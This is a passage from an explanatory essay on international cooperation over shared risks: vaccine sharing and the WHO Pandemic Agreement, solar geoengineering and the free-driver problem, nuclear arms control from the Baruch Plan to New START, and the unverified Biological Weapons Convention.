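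Rich countries also had an economic interest in sharing vaccines, because they trade with poor ones. In January 2021, Cem Çakmaklı and colleagues forecast that rich countries would bear 13% to 49% of that year's economic losses from unequal vaccination. But world trade recovered faster in 2021 than many economists had expected. The health benefits of sharing are better established than the economic ones.

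### Preparing for the next pandemic

In August 2025 the US health department said it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines do not protect well against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money should go to other types of vaccine. Protection against COVID-19 infection did fade quickly, but protection against severe illness lasted longer and accounted for most of the lives the vaccines saved.

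Warp Speed backed several types of vaccine, and there is a good argument for not relying on one. But mRNA was the fastest type in 2020, when Moderna shipped its first trial doses about six weeks after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Companies still have commercial reasons to develop mRNA medicines for other diseases, but much less reason to prepare for a pandemic that may not come for decades. If the US government stops paying for that preparation, other governments would have to fund it.

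WHO's member states have tried to settle in advance how vaccines will be distributed. In May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. According to Think Global Health, a Council on Foreign Relations website, it is the first international agreement to oblige countries to work towards spreading the manufacture of medical products more widely. Manufacturers that take part would aim to offer WHO 20% of their pandemic vaccines, at least half of them free. If the world could make 3 billion courses a year, that share would be 600 million, nearly enough for everyone in today's low-income countries.

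But countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and their benefits, as WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) explains. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

Developing countries fear that they will share samples and data but never receive the benefits promised in return. At the September 2026 talks, nearly every regional group that spoke called for binding contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). African countries want to keep samples and data under national or regional control, and to release them only to companies that have signed a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Algeria, speaking for them in November, rejected a system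 of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

Poor countries have a weak bargaining position because companies may be able to get a pathogen's genetic sequence elsewhere once one laboratory has published it. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. Stricter controls would give poor countries more leverage, but they could also delay the start of vaccine development, which in 2020 depended on scientists publishing the sequence immediately.

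Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced an agreement, though negotiators reported considerable progress in November 2026, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They plan three more rounds before a May 2027 deadline. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026).

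The United States, which paid for much of the vaccine capacity during COVID-19, left WHO in January 2026. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the agreement carries no trade penalty for countries that do not join. Even a manufacturer that has signed a contract could not deliver its doses if the country where it makes them blocked exports, as India did in 2021.

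## Solar geoengineering: a technology one state could use for everyone

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by deliberately reflecting more sunlight into space. Nobody has yet done it on a scale that affects the climate. In 2021 a government could keep vaccines for its own citizens, but a government that cooled the planet would also cool countries that wanted less cooling or none.

### How stratospheric aerosol injection works

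In the most widely studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or reflective particles about 20 km above the ground. Sulphur dioxide forms tiny droplets that scatter sunlight and can stay up for a year or more because there is no rain at that height to wash them out. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the world by about 0.5°C for a few years, according to DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026). Blocking a little under 2% of sunlight would roughly offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

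Temperatures could start to fall within months, but they would fall unevenly, and rainfall would change too. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie Europe, reports that climate models give conflicting results on whether some regions would get more rain or less. Better models would remove only part of this uncertainty, because the climate also varies by chance.

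The particles would not remove any carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep absorbing about a quarter of what people emit. This makes seawater more acidic and harms corals and shellfish. Sulphate particles would also add to air pollution and could damage the ozone layer while it is still recovering from CFCs.

In 2020 Wake Smith, a former aviation executive who teaches at Yale, estimated that each degree of cooling would cost about $18 billion a year. World military spending is about 150 times as much. Smith's figure covers a new fleet of aircraft, since existing ones can't carry heavy loads to the stratosphere, but leaves out any damage or compensation.

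The flights would have to continue until carbon dioxide had fallen far enough to make them unnecessary. The UN's climate science panel estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. Replacing 0.5°C of artificial cooling would therefore require removing about 1,100 billion tonnes from the air. At 10 billion tonnes a year, a quarter of what people now emit, this would take 110 years after emissions had reached zero.

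### The free-driver problem

One state could afford a whole solar geoengineering programme, so the state that wants the most cooling may set the temperature for everyone. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem, in contrast to the free-riding that holds back emission cuts (*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, 2015).

In a hypothetical world of three equal countries, A wants no cooling, B wants 0.5°C and C wants 1.5°C. If B starts by producing 0.5°C, C adds another 1°C. B can then stop paying, because C would rather supply the full 1.5°C than go without. By Smith's estimate, this would cost C $27 billion a year, and more than a dozen countries spend more than that on their armed forces. A gets 1.5°C more cooling than it wants, and B gets 1°C more.

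The table adds up how far each outcome is from what the three countries want. The last column assumes that a degree too much does three times as much harm as a degree too little.

| Cooling | Country that prefers it | Total harm, equal weights | Total harm, excess counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5°C | B | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5°C | C | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The best level for the three together is 0.5°C in one case and zero in the other. In both cases, the free driver's choice is the worst of the three.

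The world may use too much solar geoengineering because it is cheap, but it is likely to cut emissions too little. Emission cuts are expensive, and each country prefers that the others pay for them, as with the useful projects in the ten-state example. C can't solve the problem alone because it can't afford to replace everyone else's power stations.

Weitzman proposed that countries vote on the level of cooling and require a supermajority to raise it. In a simple version of his reasoning, more cooling is worthwhile only if the share of countries that want more, multiplied by the harm of one degree too little, exceeds the share that want less, multiplied by the harm of one degree too much. If both errors are equally harmful, a simple majority is enough, and A is outvoted at 0.5°C. If too much cooling is three times as harmful, more than three-quarters must agree, so two countries out of three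 cannot start cooling. The rule gives the best outcome in his model, but C would have no reason to obey the vote, so the agreement would not be self-enforcing.

An actor that tries to geoengineer alone may also face more constraints than the free-driver model assumes. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (November 2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature. A fleet would have to fly for years in view of satellites, and other states could impose sanctions or attack its airfields. These obstacles are a good reason to worry less about small states and billionaires, but they are less reassuring about the United States or China.

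Other countries might also threaten to warm the planet back up, for example by releasing a strong greenhouse gas. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics tested this threat in a game in which two countries can first sign a treaty and then choose their own interventions. The threat stops the free driver from simply getting its way. The two countries cool the planet together, agree to do nothing, or waste money working against each other, depending on how far apart their preferred temperatures are.

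### Termination shock

If the flights stopped suddenly, the particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two and the warming they had offset would return quickly. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock. If the particles had offset 1°C of warming and 0.8°C of it returned within ten years, the world would warm about three times as fast as it does now.

In 2018 the ecologist Christopher Trisos and his colleagues used climate models to study a sudden stop after 50 years of injections. To stay at the same temperature, plants and animals would typically have to move more than 10 km a year. In the regions richest in species, that was more than twice as fast as under ordinary climate change.

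A government facing a deadly heatwave could use solar geoengineering to cool the weather before the next election, but leave its successors with flights they could not safely stop. Later generations would have to keep paying for the flights, remove the carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, or accept rapid warming when the flights stopped. Even if the technology worked as intended, they would have less freedom to choose.

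Andy Parker and Peter Irvine, who study solar geoengineering, argued in 2018 that people had exaggerated the danger. The particles last long enough to give governments several months to restart the flights, and any of several countries could keep spare aircraft ready. Almost every government would want to prevent the shock, so they would probably cooperate. If the flights had been producing only a little cooling, stopping them would also cause only a small shock. Trisos's scenario assumes that nobody restarts the flights.

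This makes an accidental stop unlikely in normal times, but a large war or a severe pandemic could ground the fleet and prevent others from replacing it. A planned phase-out is safer, but withdrawing 1°C of cooling over 50 years still adds 0.2°C of warming per decade, which is close to the present rate.

### Attempts to control it in advance

Solar geoengineering is still in the early stage described by the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is easy to control but its effects are uncertain. AI Impacts listed it among the technologies that people had an incentive to pursue but left alone, and opponents have stopped several experiments.

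The best known was Harvard's SCoPEx, which would have released tiny quantities of particles from a balloon to study how they behave. In 2021 the team planned to test the balloon in Sweden without releasing anything, but cancelled the test after objections from environmental groups and the council that represents the Indigenous Saami people. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026).

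Make Sunsets, a small American company, attracted less scrutiny at first because it asked nobody's permission. In 2022 it launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2024) reported that, a year later, officials were still discussing how to write it into law. The company continued in the United States and sells its releases as "cooling credits". It told American regulators that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, compared with at least 15 million tonnes from the Pinatubo eruption.

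American state legislators have gone further, introducing 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 to ban solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have enacted bans, according to a report from the University of Houston Law Center (July 2026). The report recommends permits instead, which would stop unauthorised releases but allow supervised research. Many of the bills were motivated more by a conspiracy theory about poisonous aircraft trails than by the free-driver problem, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*. It counts 70 ban bills in the latest session, of which only one passed. A state ban cannot keep out particles released elsewhere.

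Governments have made even less progress together. Switzerland proposed a UN Environment Assembly resolution on geoengineering in 2019 but withdrew it after the United States and Saudi Arabia objected. In 2024, Switzerland and Monaco asked for an expert group to examine solar geoengineering. Some opponents feared that this would ease pressure on big polluters, and delegates dropped the motion (Ross, *Safety fears stall U.N. bid to examine sun-blocking climate change tech*, Reuters). At the next assembly, in December 2025, nobody proposed a resolution on solar geoengineering (Hassan and Thompson, *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, 2025).

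Since 2022 a group of academics has campaigned for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. Governments that joined would refuse to fund development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or use the technology. Biermann and Gupta, who both take part in the campaign, report in *A paradigm shift?* that hundreds of researchers have signed an open letter in support and that African countries called for non-use at the 2024 assembly. The agreement remains a proposal, and no treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering.

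### Public and private research

Britain is funding research openly. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on 22 projects, some of them outdoors. As of April 2026, the agency had not confirmed any outdoor sites in the United Kingdom, according to its programme director (Symes, 2026, in *Exploring Climate Cooling*). The agency reports that by mid-2026 only one project had used ARIA funding to carry out an outdoor experiment, which involved pumping seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. A planned experiment will carry mineral dust into the stratosphere in a box and bring all of it back down.

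Stardust Solutions is an Israeli-American company founded in 2023 by two former Israeli government physicists and a colleague. It has raised $75 million, roughly as much as ARIA's whole programme. It wants governments as customers and has hired lobbyists in Washington. For years, scientists had to sign non-disclosure agreements to study its technology. In May 2026 it revealed that its particles are made of silica, according to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*. The company has also published its own safety principles and has no current plans for outdoor tests, according to SRM360's *Stardust*.

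Supporters of research see this sequence as a warning, because opposition stopped a university project that published its plans while a secretive company raised money. But Stardust began a year before Harvard cancelled its project, so the cancellation cannot have caused the company's creation. In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, Bruggink, Low and colleagues, who belong to the non-use campaign, ask why research advocates are surprised that someone wants to sell what the research makes possible.

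### Whether to do the research

Supporters of research mainly argue that a government may want to use solar geoengineering in an emergency, and that deciding in ignorance would be dangerous. Laboratory work and small experiments can show how particles clump together or affect ozone, but not what would happen to the monsoon, because an experiment large enough to change the climate measurably would amount to using the technology. So research can rule out some bad materials and plans, but a government would still not know all the effects when it first decided whether to use the technology on a large scale.

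They also want people to compare the risks with those of warming. Symes points out that current policies would lead to at least 2.8°C of warming. A 2024 study led by Anthony Harding estimated that using solar geoengineering to cool the planet by 1°C would prevent about 400,000 heat-related deaths a year, 13 times the number it would cause through air pollution and ozone damage. This is a strong argument against dismissing the technology, though the estimate leaves out changes in rainfall, wars over how much to cool, and termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the cooling suddenly stopped. Opponents can fairly add that cutting emissions would prevent many of the same deaths without those risks.

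Whether research would weaken emission cuts depends partly on how people react to the prospect of geoengineering, and experiments have mostly found that they don't reduce their efforts. In 2016 Christine Merk and her colleagues gave more than 650 Germans the chance to pay for reductions in carbon emissions. Those who first read about aerosol injection paid for more reductions than the others. In a 2022 experiment by Talbot Andrews and colleagues, one player in each group decided whether to use geoengineering and the others decided how much to contribute to preventing a climate disaster. The contributors didn't contribute less when the first player used geoengineering, but first players expected them to and so avoided using it, which left everyone worse off.

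We can learn little from these experiments about governments and oil companies, which have much more to gain from delay than a volunteer with a few euros. No government has yet had a working alternative to emission cuts, so nobody can observe what one would do. The fear is still reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Another objection is that research creates momentum towards use, as scientists, companies and officials come to depend on it. Funding nearly tripled in 2025, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, a briefing from opponents of the technology. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate, a subject most scientists once avoided (Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026)). But research does not always lead to use. Scientists ran about a dozen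 experiments on fertilising the ocean with iron to absorb carbon, and in 2013 governments agreed to rules that permit research but not commercial use. By 2025 too few countries had ratified those rules for them to take legal effect, yet no industry has developed. Rules that permit only research would be harder to maintain for a company that already has $75 million from investors.

The hardest objection to solar geoengineering to answer is that nobody has the authority to choose the world's temperature. Supporters reply that nobody consented to global warming either, and that the people who suffer most from heat might want to be cooler. However, in August 2023 the environment ministers of Africa, the hottest continent, called for a global mechanism to prevent its use.

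## Nuclear and biological weapons: agreements with and without inspection

Governments have spent eighty years trying to limit nuclear weapons and more than fifty trying to abolish biological ones. International inspectors visit nuclear plants in most countries that have them, and American and Russian inspectors used to count the warheads on each other's missiles. No inspectors police the ban on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it from the start.

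### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described what he called the security dilemma. A state that builds weapons only for defence also becomes more able to attack. Its neighbours can't be sure of its intentions, so they arm too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Both sides end up poorer and no safer. Unlike the competition for power that Dafoe describes, this can happen even if neither side hopes to gain anything.

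In a simple example, the best outcome for each of two states is that neither arms, but each fears that the other will arm in secret. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the states.

| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival arms in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −10 |
| Arm | 3 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is worth 4p − 10(1 − p) and arming is worth 3p + (1 − p). Restraint is better only if p is above 11/12, or about 92%, and few governments are ever that sure of a rival's restraint.

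Now suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme early enough for the state to catch up, so that it loses 1 instead of 10 if the rival cheats. Restraint is then the better choice whenever p is above two-thirds. Even if the rival is no more honest than before, the state can choose restraint on much weaker evidence that the rival will comply. A rival that expects inspectors to find its programme also has less reason to start one.

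### The plan of 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many of the scientists who had built them expected an arms race. The State Department asked five consultants how to prevent one. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that no country should own the means of making a bomb. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who commissioned it.

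The consultants did not think a ban policed only by inspectors would work. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the report, the authority would also do its own research, because inspectors who only policed others would fall behind and fail to recognise new threats.

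The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and would still have plants of their own. The government would need many months to build a bomb, which would give the others time to respond.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no member of the UN Security Council able to veto it, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

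Under the Baruch Plan, the authority would first survey uranium deposits and take over the plants. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the controls were working. Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, and only then discuss how to check that everyone had complied. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

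Each side's proposed order put nearly all the risk on the other. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreigners and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet order, the United States would destroy its few bombs without knowing what was happening in Soviet laboratories, when it was sending its soldiers home and Soviet troops remained in central Europe. Rivals can sometimes solve this kind of problem by trading small concessions, but the Americans could not give up their knowledge of how to build a bomb.

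Neither side changed its position in six months of talks. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### Whether a deal was available

Historians disagree about whose fault this was and whether better terms could have succeeded. Some think the Americans designed the offer to preserve their advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. Washington never considered concessions on the main points, so nobody found out how Stalin would have responded. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither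 government was ready to take the risks the other demanded.

Others think no terms would have satisfied Stalin, who in August 1945 had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

Recently released cables from Stalin's archive show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies under the Security Council. But the historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that Stalin expected or even wanted an agreement. A month earlier, a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the country looked bad because it seemed to oppose any inspection, so the offer may have been meant mainly to improve its image. Forty years later,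 Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. That seems right for 1946. It is less certain for 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union before anyone had a working bomb. They refused, though Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project. Even in 1946, the United States formally offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, an offer most people would have called naive a year earlier.

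### Bans on testing

Later agreements were much less ambitious. In the 1950s American and Soviet nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and parents learned that it was reaching their children's milk. The two governments and Britain discussed a complete ban on tests but could not agree on inspections. Seismometers of the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit seven suspicious sites a year, while the Soviet Union offered three.

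In 1963 the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty needed no inspectors because each side could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space without entering the other's territory. It ended most of the fallout but not the arms race, and the superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It then stalled in the US Senate over accusations of Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. Part of the trouble was that the hard rock under the main Soviet site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were. The size of the seismic signal, m, is roughly a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield), where a depends on the rock. If a is 0.35 higher at the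 Soviet site, an analyst using the Nevada formula would overestimate every yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and mistake a legal test of 150 kilotons for one of about 440. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion directly, and the treaty took effect two years later.

The UN General Assembly adopted a complete ban on nuclear tests in September 1996, with a worldwide network of sensors to monitor it. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the ban, according to the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. It still has no legal force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has never ratified it and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, none of the three has announced a nuclear explosion since 1996.

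That voluntary restraint is now in doubt. In October 2025 President Trump ordered officials to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the order went to the defence department, which does not test nuclear weapons, and that nobody could tell whether it meant explosions or only missile flights. The United States would lose more than it gained from explosive tests. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected other countries to follow with their own, which would let them catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests, while China has carried out 45.

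American officials also accuse China of hiding nuclear tests by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion inside a large cavity so that it sends out a much weaker shock wave. China denies this. On 30 September 2026, the US nuclear weapons agency set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled explosion, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). Explosions small enough to hide this way are less useful for designing new weapons, but a suspicion that nobody can disprove may be enough to end the moratorium.

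### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that would forgo the bomb, and hundreds of reactors followed around the world, as *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes. This spread some of the skills and materials that a weapons programme needs. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

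The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the offer into obligations. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. In return, they could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Almost every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

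The inspectors work much like accountants:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50, sends out 45 and has 97 left, then 8 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a first bomb. But in a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals, and cloth swabs that pick up traces of material. The 1946 consultants had thought this kind of inspection inadequate on its own, according to the American weapons plant Y-12's own history.

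Iraq showed the weakness of inspecting only declared sites. Inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site in the 1980s, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in buildings that the inspectors had no right to enter. The world learned how far the scientists had got only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement that gives it access to undeclared sites at short notice. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

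### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Roughly 30 countries have at some time considered or started a weapons programme, so most of them stopped.

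Kennedy's figure was a warning about what would happen if diplomacy failed, and politicians have reasons to make such warnings alarming, so the gap between 20 and nine cannot measure what the treaty achieved. Countries with no interest in the bomb were also the quickest to join. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. No statistical method can fully account for what governments privately wanted, but the result is some evidence that the treaty made a difference.

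American protection probably mattered at least as much. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs fairly quickly, but they relied on a promise that the United States would defend them. Such alliances also gave Washington leverage. South Korea gave up a secret programme in the 1970s after American officials warned that the whole relationship was at risk. Studies of sanctions can easily miss the effect of such threats, because countries that fear sanctions stop before anyone imposes them. The cases researchers observe are therefore mostly countries that persist despite the threat, such as North Korea.

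Cost and difficulty stopped others. Libya bought enrichment equipment on the black market but never got it to work properly. Sweden's armed forces realised in the 1960s that a bomb would use up money they wanted for aircraft. By then many Swedes also thought a respectable country should not have one. That opinion spread more widely after 1968, and the treaty encouraged it. These causes are hard to separate because they reinforced one another. An ally's promise reduced the need for a bomb, which made the expense harder to justify, and inspections reassured neighbours who might otherwise have started their own programmes.

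If American protection is a large part of why some countries have not built nuclear weapons, they may build them if that protection ends. Military action can also weaken inspections. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that the IAEA had been monitoring, and Iran then restricted the inspectors' access.

### Limits on American and Russian arsenals

According to widely used independent estimates, the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by about 83%, from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,200 at the start of 2025. The United States and Russia still own nearly nine-tenths of them.

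Arms agreements that limit only what each side can observe tend to shift competition to weapons they don't cover. The first limits on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, in 1972, applied to missile launchers because silos and submarines could be counted by satellite. Both countries promised not to hide their launchers or interfere with the satellites. But satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so both countries fitted missiles with several each, adding thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

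Inspections also made it possible to limit warheads. Under New START, a treaty signed in 2010, each country could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads and inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host country opened its nose while keeping the warheads covered. The inspectors could then count the covered objects without learning their design.

Treaties explain only part of the decline in nuclear arsenals. The largest cuts came when the Cold War ended and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could justify the expense. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev separately announced withdrawals of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, with no treaty or inspections. A security dilemma eases quickly once both sides stop expecting a war, but it can also return quickly.

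Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19. Russia refused to restart them and suspended its participation in 2023, a year after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while Russia and the United States negotiated, but President Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that includes China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

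The American argument has some force, because Putin's offer came without inspections and China is expanding its arsenal quickly. But Russia's envoy in Geneva said that the United States wanted to be free to use its spare capacity, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. American missiles can carry more warheads than the treaty allowed, and the extra warheads are in storage.

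China is reluctant to join largely because its arsenal is smaller, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000. A common ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal, and a ceiling of 600 would require cuts that neither the United States nor Russia would consider. Each government can present its position as reasonable while all three keep building weapons.

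In September a Kremlin spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents then discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, calls this useful but "woefully insufficient". The same countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022, and the five countries' regular talks since 2010 have produced no concrete results.

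*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear sites. China has never accepted formal inspections of its nuclear weapons, so even a few visits would be new.

### The ban on biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Public anger over chemical weapons made the decision popular. Thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah in 1968, and American forces were spraying herbicides in Vietnam.

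The strategic reasons were more important. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. They also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States, with its thousands of nuclear warheads, had little to gain from a weapon that almost any state could afford. In this case, the government's short-term interest coincided with the long-run interest of humanity.

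The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work on germs for peaceful and protective purposes. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and the United States did not insist on them, partly because it had already decided it did not want the weapons. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The ban now binds 189 countries but still has no independent body to check compliance (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

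The Soviet Union was one of three governments chosen to keep the treaty's official documents. At about the same time, it began a large expansion of its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian medical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured the old American weapons sites and found them abandoned.

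In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. American scientists who visited the city then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its laboratories, but it never opened the military ones, and the visits ended within a few years.

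Other countries therefore learned the truth from an accident and a defector, more than ten years late. Western intelligence agencies had suspected a programme but badly underestimated it.

### The failed protocol and the current talks

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would require countries to declare their main biological facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Supporters replied that no system catches everyone, and that a government with something to hide would at least have to tell more lies. Both arguments were probably correct, so the disagreement was about how much a small chance of detection is worth.

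The members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2022 to discuss verification again. That year Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories and asked the Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with Russia. The treaty has no inspectors who could have tested the accusation, so each country could believe whichever side it already preferred.

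A working group has since been drafting proposals for a review conference in 2027. By late August 2026 its members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because no paragraph is final until everyone accepts the whole document. Exporting countries want to decide for themselves which biological equipment to sell, while importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this as one of the most contested issues. The United States has questioned language about legally binding verification, and Iran and Russia have raised objections to the draft.

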